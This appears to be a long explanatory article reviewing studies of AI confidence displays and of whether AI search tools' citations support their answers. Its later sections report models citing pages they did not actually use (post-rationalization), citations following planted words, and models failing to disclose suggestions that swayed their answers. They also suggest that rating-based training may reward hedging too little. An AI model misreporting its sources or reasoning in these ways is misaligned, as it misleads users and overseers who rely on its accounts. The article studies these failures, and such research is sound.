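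The drawback of withholding the answer was clearest in the jar task, where participants had to do the last step of the arithmetic themselves. The share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate.

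Participants' own confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they made the right choice. When each group is considered separately, this difference was clear only in the group that saw highlighting, which was meant to show people where to doubt the advice. In the group that saw the disclaimer, people who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than those who followed right advice.

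### Labels, percentages and shaded words

Two larger or more detailed experiments from 2026 give little reason to expect confidence numbers to help more. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot of a chatbot's reply about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. They independently varied whether the reply was right and whether it carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%".

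On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of replies labeled with high confidence at 3.77 on average, and those labeled with low confidence at 3.62. Anyone who took the percentages literally should have rated a reply labeled 85% much higher than one labeled 30%. Right and wrong replies had the same two averages, so an uninformative label affected people's ratings as much as the replies' actual accuracy did, and both effects were small. The wrong replies included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose five times too high.

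The effect may be small partly because people disagree about what the number means. In the same team's interviews with eight users, people variously took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. Even a perfectly calibrated 85% would mislead someone who thinks it means the answer has been verified.

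Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested displays of a model's actual confidence. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. None of the displays improved participants' accuracy, which was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. These differences could be due to chance.

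The displays changed people's behavior, sometimes for the worse. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often, both when it was right (89% against 83%) and when it was wrong (57% against 52%). Perhaps the many unshaded words reassured them, even though a word's probability mostly reflects how predictable the phrasing is. People who saw scores for each step opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display, and also made fewer web searches. The researchers suggest that these people felt able to judge the answer from the display. If so, they relied on numbers the model had produced itself instead of checks that could have found an error.

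This experiment can't show whether more accurate confidence scores would have helped, because the researchers deliberately didn't select for accurate ones, and models of this kind are often overconfident. GPT-4o mini is also far behind current models, and the houseplant and medicine replies were fixed screenshots. A current model's confidence may well be a better signal, but people would still read a percentage in several different ways.

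### The appeal of a confident answer

People say they want to know when a model is unsure. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, 79% considered this important for medical advice. But users like a system less when it expresses doubt. In a study by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the assistant at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. One participant called the assistant "very non-committal". Bo and colleagues found that people rated advice as less helpful with any of their three changes, and that highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

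A developer who judges a design by user ratings would therefore have a reason to leave out expressions of doubt, or to word them too mildly to have much effect. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce people's willingness to use the assistant (3.36), but they also did less to stop people from accepting wrong answers. Measuring satisfaction wouldn't reveal the harm either. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing cars in which people found a language model more satisfying than ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate.

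Training could add to this pressure. If the people who rate a model's replies dislike hedges as much as these users did, training on their ratings will teach the model to hedge less, even when its confidence is low. The benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize already reward guessing. But none of these experiments measured raters' preferences, and raters who check the facts might prefer a hedged answer to a confident mistake.

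When Warren and colleagues revealed which replies were wrong, trust fell further if the reply had expressed high confidence, perhaps partly because trust had started higher. One interviewee said they would be "very mad" about such an error and would probably stop using AI. But users can react only to errors they discover, which in ordinary use may be few.

Users might also dislike hedging less if the hedges were more accurate. Participants in the medical experiment saw hedges on half of the answers, whether or not the answer was right. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of a music recommender in which accurate signals of confidence raised trust the most, without encouraging overreliance.

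### When displayed confidence has helped

People use a reliable confidence score when they have a chance to learn that it is reliable. Kapoor and colleagues had 181 people take a 60-question multiple-choice exam with answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model. Depending on the group, the confidence score beside each answer came from prompting the model without extra training, from a version of the model trained to predict its own errors, or from a random number generator. People followed the answer more often when the trained score was high than when it was low, but they mostly ignored the random scores. They were shown the correct answer after every question, so they could learn whether their scores were reliable. The people who judged a single screenshot couldn't, which may be why random labels influenced them.

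Participants used the scores sensibly, but their average accuracy did not rise much. The weakest participants gained the most, though each group had only about 20 people. Some described simple rules, such as accepting any answer with a score above 45%. That makes sense in a multiple-choice exam if the alternative is a blind guess, but it would be reckless for a drug dose. The researchers had first tried the study with answers from GPT-3.5, which were so accurate on the chosen subjects that participants rightly accepted nearly all of them, so a confidence score could have improved few decisions.

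Even good confidence scores leave some errors that users can't find. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarizes an earlier study in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. Users also need an alternative to the answers they doubt. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had none, whereas those in the medical hedging experiment could search.

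For a warning to make users rely less on a model, the alternative to using its answer also has to be easy enough. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited text that a model had written about scientific papers. Compared with ordinary citations, a display that marked unsupported claims and omissions lowered the researchers' trust in the model, but they relied on its text just as much. Rewriting the text would have been hard work, and they had limited time.

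More specific signals seem to help most. Blanchard and colleagues review work in which people in three domains relied on an AI more appropriately after reading descriptions of where it tended to fail. Unlike a general warning, these descriptions give people a reason to check some answers and not others. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which programmers finished faster when a tool highlighted the code they would probably need to edit. Programmers can act on those highlights directly, whereas an improbable word may need no correction.

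## How often do cited sources support the answer?

A citation is more specific than a warning or a confidence score because it gives the user a page to check a particular claim against. It helps only if the page exists and supports the claim. Since 2023, researchers have audited search tools by asking them many questions and comparing the answers with the cited pages.

### What an audit can measure

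*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. Most audits cover the first two, but their counting methods differ.

Suppose someone asks when the Alder Street library opened, and a search tool gives this invented answer:

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain |
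|---|---|---|
| The library opened in 1924. | A and B | Both give the date. |
| It holds 60,000 books and lends them free of charge. | C and D | C gives the number of books but doesn't mention charges. D is a dead link. |
| It closes on Mondays. | None | A lists the opening hours, which confirm it. |

The same answer then gets five different scores:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Links that work | 3 of 4 (75%) |
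| Citations that support their sentence | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Sentences that their own citations fully support | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Sentences that any of the cited pages fully supports | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Answers with full support | 0 of 1 (0%) |

All three sentences may be true, and a user who only wanted the date has a right answer with good evidence behind it.

Researchers call the second measure *citation precision* and the third *citation recall*. A tool could get high recall by citing every page on the web after every sentence, but its precision would be very low. If it instead cited one page correctly and left every other sentence without a source, it would have perfect precision but low recall.

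The last measure is the strictest, because an answer fails if even one of its claims is unsupported. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being supported, 73% of answers with three claims would pass, but only 35% of answers with ten.

### The first audits

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four tools on 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four paid raters assessed the answers and then read the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

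| Tool | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat had the worst citations and the highest usefulness rating. Liu and colleagues think this is because tools that stay close to their sources often copy sentences that don't answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate statements about biological evolution. In Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), a news article about the study, Liu concludes that people should be most suspicious of the most convincing statements. The data don't quite show that, because the correlation between citation precision and usefulness (−0.96) compares four tools, not the sentences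 within one tool's answers.

The standard also required a source for every sentence about the outside world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic", so a sentence could fail even when its truth was not in doubt.

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes an early 2025 test of a more basic skill, identifying a news article from an excerpt. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. In Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 citations led to error pages.

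Few people use a chatbot to trace a quotation, so the 60% doesn't measure the error rate for everyday questions. But the test did show that a normal-looking link could lead nowhere. A user can discover a dead link with one click, but has to read a real page to find out that it doesn't support a claim.

Language models' medical answers often contain statements that their cited sources don't fully support. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, a system that compares statements with their sources, and had doctors check its judgments independently. They tested seven models on 800 questions, producing 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported. For OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported,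 and nearly half of responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

Those two figures for GPT-4o suggest that its unsupported statements were concentrated in some of its responses. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of responses with five statements would be fully supported, but slightly more than half of GPT-4o's responses were.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended such tests to "deep research" tools, which search repeatedly and write a long report. They asked nine systems 303 questions on public debates and specialist subjects. GPT-5 judged whether any page the system listed supported each relevant statement. For OpenAI's deep research tool, 12.5% of relevant statements had no support, compared with 58.9% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search and 97.5% for Perplexity's deep research tool.

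GPT-5 was partly grading its own work, but favoritism doesn't easily explain these results, since one GPT-5 product did very well and another did badly. The finding that 97.5% of Perplexity's relevant statements lacked support is harder to believe. Its reports averaged about six citations each, and 58% of those supported their statements, or three or four per report. But if only 2.5% of the roughly seven relevant statements in each report had support, there was fewer than one supported relevant statement for every five reports. Nearly all of the good citations would have to belong to statements that GPT-5 had judged irrelevant. That is possible, but it would make the 97.5% a poor description of the reports as a whole.

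### Google's AI Overviews

Google places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary results of many searches. The startup Oumi tested for The New York Times how often these summaries were right and how often their sources supported them. The Times published the results in April 2026, and the Miami Herald reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with known answers. A program opened each search in a browser, recorded the overview and collected the text it cited. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited text supported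 each claim.

An overview counted as correct if it gave the right answer to the question, whatever else it said, but as fully supported only if the cited text backed every claim in it, including background the user hadn't asked for.

| Result | Gemini 2, October 2025 | Gemini 3, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Share of correct overviews without full support | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |
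| Correct without full support | about 31% | about 52% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

(The "about" figures follow from the others.) Counting claims instead of overviews, the cited text supported 67% of claims in February.

Some of the wrong overviews cited the right page. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organization's list of members, which includes him, but said there was no record of his induction. Another overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, a year too late. It cited a Facebook page that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that an overview also misread a tourism website and named the wrong river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina.

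Suppose a user accepted only overviews with full support. Of every 100 overviews in February, this rule would have kept 39 correct ones and discarded 52 other correct ones. Its effect on accuracy depends on how often *wrong* overviews have full support. If 44% of them do, the same share as among correct ones, accuracy among the accepted overviews stays at 91%. If only 10% of them do, it rises to 98%.

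The rule is stricter than most users need. Someone looking up a date needs the sources to support only that date, not every other claim in the overview. The 39% therefore understates how often users could confirm the answer to their question.

### Why accuracy and support can move in opposite directions

With Gemini 3, the share of correct overviews rose by six points, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell by about 15. Gemini 3 may have answered some extra questions correctly without finding sources for them, but that explains only part of the change. Even if none of the newly correct overviews had full support, others must have lost the support they had before.

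One possible cause is that the newer model can answer more questions from its training alone. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was right 72% of the time, and Google says AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results. A model can give a correct answer from its training even when the retrieved text doesn't contain it. The citation may then lead to a page on the right subject that doesn't include the fact.

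Longer answers could have the same effect, because each added claim is another one that the cited sources might not support, and an overview needs every claim supported to count as fully supported. If a model adds two sentences of true background that the sources don't cover, the overview will score worse on this measure even though the added sentences are correct.

A model that writes better may also copy less from its sources. The tools that Liu and colleagues tested had higher citation precision when their wording was closer to the cited pages. Combining several pages into one clear statement can make an answer more useful, but it also gives the model more chances to add a detail that none of the pages contains.

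The last possibility is that the measurement changed rather than the answers. Oumi analyzed only AI Overviews in which every citation linked to a particular passage on a page, and it compared the claims with those passages, not with the whole pages. If Google's newer system picked out shorter passages, measured support would fall even if the full pages backed the claims just as well. Oumi acknowledges that Google's system may also use other text from the page, or sources that it doesn't show. Oumi also suggests that models that reason before answering may hallucinate more, but its figures aren't enough to separate this from the other explanations.

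Support can also rise while accuracy falls, if a tool copies more closely from pages that are wrong.

### Google's objections

A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told The New York Times that the study had "serious holes". Google's main complaints were that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Google prefers a version that it has fact-checked, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' accuracy on the two versions differs by only about three percentage points.

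That reasonably answers the first complaint but not the second, because both versions contain the same kind of question. The Decoder notes that SimpleQA's questions are deliberately tricky, since at least one AI model had to get each one wrong before it could enter the set. The 9% error rate is therefore probably too high for ordinary searches. The newspaper's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour has the same weakness, because it applies that rate to all of Google's five trillion searches a year. It also counts searches that produce no overview.

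Google's complaints matter less for the support figures, because a mistake in the answer key doesn't affect whether a page backs a claim. Obscure questions might still lower support if fewer web pages answer them.

Others objected that one AI system was grading another. Oumi replied that people had checked a sample of the judgments. On 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi++ made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Errors at that rate are too few to explain the finding that a third of claims lack support, but the sample was small and included no inaccurate overviews.

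Oumi also has a commercial interest, because it sells a platform for building models like HallOumi and advertises that platform in its article about the study. It had not publicly released HallOumi++ when it published the results, so outsiders couldn't rerun the test with the same checker. These are good reasons to look for other audits of the same product, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

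*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an academic audit from May, found that nearly one in nine claims was unsupported, compared with Oumi's one in three. The tricky questions and the comparison with short passages may account for much of the difference. Even at the lower rate, 44% of overviews with five claims would contain at least one unsupported claim, if such claims occur independently. If they cluster, as they seemed to in GPT-4o's medical answers, fewer overviews would be affected, but each of those would contain more unsupported claims.

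### Can a program judge support?

Reading every cited page is slow, so nearly all recent audits rely on software. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used GPT-5 to make about 80,000 judgments and had people check 100 of them. The correlation between GPT-5's labels and the human ones was 0.62, which would mean about 81% agreement if "supported" and "unsupported" were equally common. When Liu and colleagues had three people judge the same 250 answers, pairs of them agreed a little more than 82% of the time on the hardest kind of judgment. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as support, and better software wouldn't remove it.

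Errors by the checker distort results most when a search tool is good. Let *u* be the true share of unsupported claims, *s* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The audit will then report

measured share = *us* + (1 − *u*)*f*.

If a checker flags 90% of unsupported claims (*s*) and 10% of supported ones (*f*), its accuracy depends on the tool being audited. When half of the tool's claims are unsupported, the audit reports 50%, which is correct. When only 10% are unsupported, it reports 18%, and half of the flagged claims are actually supported. When none are unsupported, it still reports 10%. A checker that was accurate enough for the tools of 2023 may therefore be too inaccurate for tools that make fewer unsupported claims.

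A checker's error rates can also change with the material. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, compared eight automatic checkers with human judgments on four sets of answers. They scored them by discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. Three of the eight show the pattern:

| Checker | Short factual answers | Long explanations | Search engine answers | Expert questions |
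|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to judge whether one text implies another | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore, which measures similarity between texts | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck, built to check claims against documents | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The first model was the best of the eight on short answers but did no better than chance on long explanations. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because the same model did best on another set of long answers. None of the eight was close to the best on all four sets, and all of them did poorly on the expert questions.

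Choosing a checker by its past results worked poorly. When Ding and colleagues picked the checker with the best average on three of the four sets and used it on the fourth, it scored 0.17 below the best available checker. MiniCheck was the safest single choice, scoring 0.04 below the best checker on average.

A large language model judges support more consistently than the other checkers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four sets, though it cost about 100 times as much as the others and gave no usable score for 15% of the items. Adding a second model to confirm the first is a limited safeguard, because models that share a mistaken idea of what counts as support will confirm each other's errors. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with each other at 0.83 but with people at only about 0.47.

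Some models have struggled even to tell whether a source exists. *GhostCite* (2026) let 13 models search online while checking 100 references, half of them invalid. Their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 88% of the valid references. A user may therefore gain very little by asking a model like these to check its own bibliography.

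Automatic audits also miss the pages that their software can't read. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) collected 112,000 responses from ten models with web search, tried to download every page cited, and obtained the pages at 58.3% of the distinct addresses. The software obeyed websites' instructions to automated visitors, so many of the pages it missed would open normally in a user's browser. Nobody knows whether the missing pages support the claims that cite them as often as the downloaded pages do.

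### What has improved

Support seems to have become more common since 2023. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants in the second half of 2025 on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on subjects such as health and the war in Ukraine. They asked about each claim both as a skeptic and as a believer. The cited pages supported 86% of Perplexity's factual statements, 85% of GPT-5's, 83% of GPT-4o's and 74% of those from Alibaba's Qwen Chat. Whether the user sounded skeptical made almost no difference to these figures.

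These results are not directly comparable with the 51.5% from 2023. An AI model judged whether the sources supported each statement, and if a statement had no citation of its own, the researchers compared it with every page cited in the conversation. In the library example, the third sentence would count as supported under that rule. Fact-checkers had also written about every claim beforehand, so good pages were easy to find. For claims of local interest, GPT-4o's figure fell to 75%.

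The questions asked may matter as much as the tool. Vykopal and colleagues found that cited sources supported 85% of GPT-5's statements. In the same half-year, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found support for only 41% of the relevant statements from GPT-5 with web search, but they asked about contested policies and specialist research and used a different judge.

Invented sources have become less of a problem than real sources that don't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three Chinese models on unsolved biomedical research questions. Almost all the papers they cited existed, except for those cited by GLM-5.1, which often made up clinical trial registration numbers. Of the 4,649 citations to real papers, 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it, and 16% didn't support it at all. A second AI judge put that last figure at 11%. Unsolved questions are a hard test because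 no paper contains the answer, so a model has to build a case from partial evidence.

*Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3 in selected PET/CT clinical scenarios* reports a similar pattern in a small test of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 on medical scans. Only two of the 27 tasks had invalid references, but just nine had references that were valid in every respect. In most of the others, the researchers had to search for the article themselves, or a reference was outdated or too general. A reference to an entire manual, for example, may be almost useless to a user in a hurry.

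All of these models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, whose citations may well support their answers more often. The newer models' higher accuracy alone is no evidence of that, given what happened when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Better support scores also wouldn't show whether the cited pages are reliable. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran the pages cited by four search tools through a detector, which classed about 16% of them as AI-generated. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage, to the reliability of the source.

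## What does a supporting source leave unproved?

A search tool's answers could still mislead people even if it passed every audit in the last section, so that each link opened and each page backed the sentence that cited it. The page may be wrong, may not suit the question or may be contradicted by other pages. The model also may not have used the page at all.

### Wrong and outdated pages

A model that sticks closely to its sources will repeat their mistakes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) showed this in *Cited but Unused*, using questions whose answers contained a number, often a year. They changed that number to a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the questions again. The largest model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, gave 420 answers that they could classify. It repeated the false number without comment in 224 of them. In another 140, it gave the false number but added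 the true one and wrote that the source seemed to be wrong. The other 56 answers kept the original number. The five smaller models almost never pointed out the conflict.

The false sources in the experiment were unusually convincing because all the passages agreed. On the web, other pages would often contradict a wrong date. Current models are also much stronger than the ones tested and may notice such errors more often.

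A cited page can also be out of date. If the Alder Street library, the invented example from the last section, began opening on Mondays last month, an old page of opening hours would still fully support the sentence "It closes on Mondays". Unless the page is dated, reading it carefully will only make a user more confident in the wrong answer.

### Unsuitable pages

*Verified Misguidance*, the audit of ten models with web search, also examines whether the cited pages suited the questions. The researchers took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask one another for expert advice. They chose subjects in which companies have a commercial interest in the answer, such as medicine, home improvement and personal finance. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then classified 761,495 citations, which gave three scores for each:

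| Measure | Example of a failure | Citations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: the page's purpose fits what the user wanted | An advertisement cited for a factual question | 5.1% |
| Suitability: this type of publisher is credible enough for the subject | A personal blog cited on a medical question | 27.1% |
| Fidelity: the sentence reflects the page | A claim that the page doesn't contain | 30.6% |

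Fidelity is roughly what the last section called support. The published overlaps between the measures imply that about 30% of the citations that passed on fidelity failed on suitability, slightly more than the 27.1% of all citations that failed on it. Checking support therefore did not help filter out unsuitable sources.

When someone asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cited a fitness app's marketing blog. The cited text about dizziness and bleeding matched the blog almost word for word, and the advice is probably sound. But the suitability score comes from a fixed table of subjects and types of publisher, so a blog on a medical subject gets the lowest mark whatever it contains. A failure therefore shows only that the source was of a risky type, although a hundred specialists broadly agreed with the table. The table is also stricter for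 medicine, law and finance, which partly explains why 38.3% of citations failed in those fields, compared with 21.1% in others.

Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 failed on suitability in 8.0% of citations and on fidelity in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku failed on suitability in 30.1% and on fidelity in 12.3%. But Anthropic's fidelity failure rates may be too low. For its models, the researchers checked text from a field called "cited_text" in the company's output. If that field holds a quotation from the page instead of the model's own sentence, as the blood donation example suggests, they were checking the quotation against its own source, and it could hardly fail. The other four companies show a similar trade-off, from OpenAI (12% on suitability and 44% on fidelity) to Perplexity (30% and 28%), though four is a small sample.

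Two models from the same company usually had similar results, even if one was larger. The company accounted for 96% of the variance between models in suitability and 88% in fidelity, whereas grouping the models into random pairs would account for about 44%. The researchers think this is because each company's search system picks the pages before the model writes. A user who switches to a company's better model may therefore get better answers from the same sort of pages.

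### Omitted evidence and unsupported conclusions

A model looking for evidence on whether a supplement relieves joint pain might find one trial in which it helped and nine in which it didn't, then cite only the favorable trial. Its answer would be badly misleading even though the citation was accurate.

How much a supporting page proves depends on how the system chose it. If 80% of pages back a claim when it is true and 30% back it when it is false, a randomly chosen page that backs the claim raises the odds that it is true by a factor of 2.7 (0.8/0.3). But a system might read ten pages and show one that agrees. If the pages are independent, it will find one almost 100% of the time when the claim is true and 97% of the time when it is false, so the citation raises the odds by a factor of only 1.03.

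An answer can also combine accurate statements into a conclusion that none of its sources reaches. For example, one study might find that a drug lowers blood pressure, and another that people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes. A model could cite both for the claim that the drug prevents strokes, but neither study tested that claim, and the drug might have another effect that cancels the benefit. Martin-Boyle and colleagues list mistaken synthesis across sources among the familiar failures of sentence-level citations.

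Some of these conclusions are sound, which makes them hard to score. In another case from *Verified Misguidance*, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The page contains neither that figure nor the comment GPT-5 added to it, so the sentence got the lowest score for fidelity. But the page does give estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which work out to 99.4% surviving. GPT-5 probably did this calculation and credited the result to the CDC. The score doesn't distinguish such a calculation from an invented number.

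### Did the model use the page?

A cited page can be accurate and suitable without having played any part in the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation *faithful* if the model retrieved the page and the page both supports the statement and helped cause it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a page that supports the answer. They call this *post-rationalization*, and the resulting text is exactly the same as if the model had taken the answer from the page.

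Researchers therefore have to interfere with the sources and see what changes. They have mainly used three tests:

- **Altering the source.** If the claim changes to match, the model was using the source.
- **Removing the source.** If the model no longer makes the claim, the claim depended on the source.
- **Planting words from the answer in another passage.** If the citation moves to that passage, the model was matching words and not meaning.

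Abbas and colleagues ran a test of the first type when they inserted false numbers into the passages. A model that still gave the original number must have got it from memory, since that number no longer appeared in any passage. The share of such claims was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 13.3% for the largest and 15.7% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the remembered claims carried a citation anyway.

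These rates depend on how the researchers altered the number. Qwen2.5-14B kept the original date 8.5% of the time when they moved it by 2 to 5 years, and 17.6% of the time when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model may normally take dates from the passage but reject an absurd one, and the test would count that as answering from memory.

In ordinary use, checking whether a source supports a claim can't show whether the model remembered the claim, because the real page contains the same fact as the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues found that an automatic checker also did no better than chance on the altered passages. They give the same explanation, but it doesn't apply here because none of the altered passages contained the remembered number. The checker did badly on a task where a careful reader would have caught every case.

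### Citations that follow the words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere built for answering from documents. They took a phrase from the model's answer, added it to a relevant passage the model had not cited, and had the model answer again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time. They did not measure what happened without the added phrase.

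Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a comparison with unaltered passages. In one version of the test, they planted words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited those passages in 79% to 90% of cases. With nothing planted, it cited them in 100% of cases, because the researchers had selected passages that it cited. The high rate with planted words is therefore not evidence that the planting caused the citations.

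The researchers' main test used passages that the model had not cited for the claim, so the citation rate without planted text was zero. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

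Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training a model to answer correctly also improves its citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other teams had built from it, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows, for four sets of questions, how often the citation moved to the planted words.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
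|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Overall, the agents were no more faithful than the base model. Only one of the 12 differences was statistically clear, and in that case the agent was less faithful (R-Search on RAGTruth). This makes sense, because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets full reward for the answer. The experiment could have missed improvements smaller than about seven percentage points. The agents also had to work from five fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for their own.

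Khan and Bhuyan treat these figures as rates of unfaithful citation, which slightly overstates the result. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then chosen the citation by matching words. In that case the answer came from a retrieved source, and only the citation was wrong. They also acknowledge that the planted words are in the passage, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

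In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found signs that answering and citing can be separate processes in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other to see which ones made a citation more likely. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. When they strengthened the parts of the model involved in this decision by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had been missing, and its answers hardly changed.

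The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a model could pick out the relevant ones just by matching the name. The experiment doesn't show what the model would do with a page about Uganda that never mentions the capital. It also tested only one small model on very simple questions.

### Training a model to report what it relied on

A model could tell users which information changed its answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models do this. They gave a model a question along with information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, then asked the question four more times without that information. They classed the information as influential if the model gave that answer with it and at most once without it. They classed it as not influential if the model still gave that answer at least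 three times without it, or had not followed the information in the first place.

Each response had to end with a line stating what the answer relied on. The line can be wrong in two ways. An *omission* leaves out information that was influential, and a *false attribution* names information that wasn't. To train the models, the researchers took their own responses, replaced the last line with the one that the removal test showed to be correct, and trained them on the result. These are the error rates for users' suggestions:

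| Model | Omissions: before | After | False attributions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 14% | 1% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 6% | 21% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version based on Qwen | 66% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version based on Llama | 56% | 19% | 19% | 12% |

The trained Qwen3-8B mentioned a suggestion in 86% of the cases where the suggestion influenced its answer and 14% of those where it didn't, so a mention multiplies the odds of influence by about six. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had no such training, the rates were 55% and 23%, so a mention multiplies the odds by 2.4. Nine of the 11 leading models tested mentioned an influential suggestion less than a third of the time.

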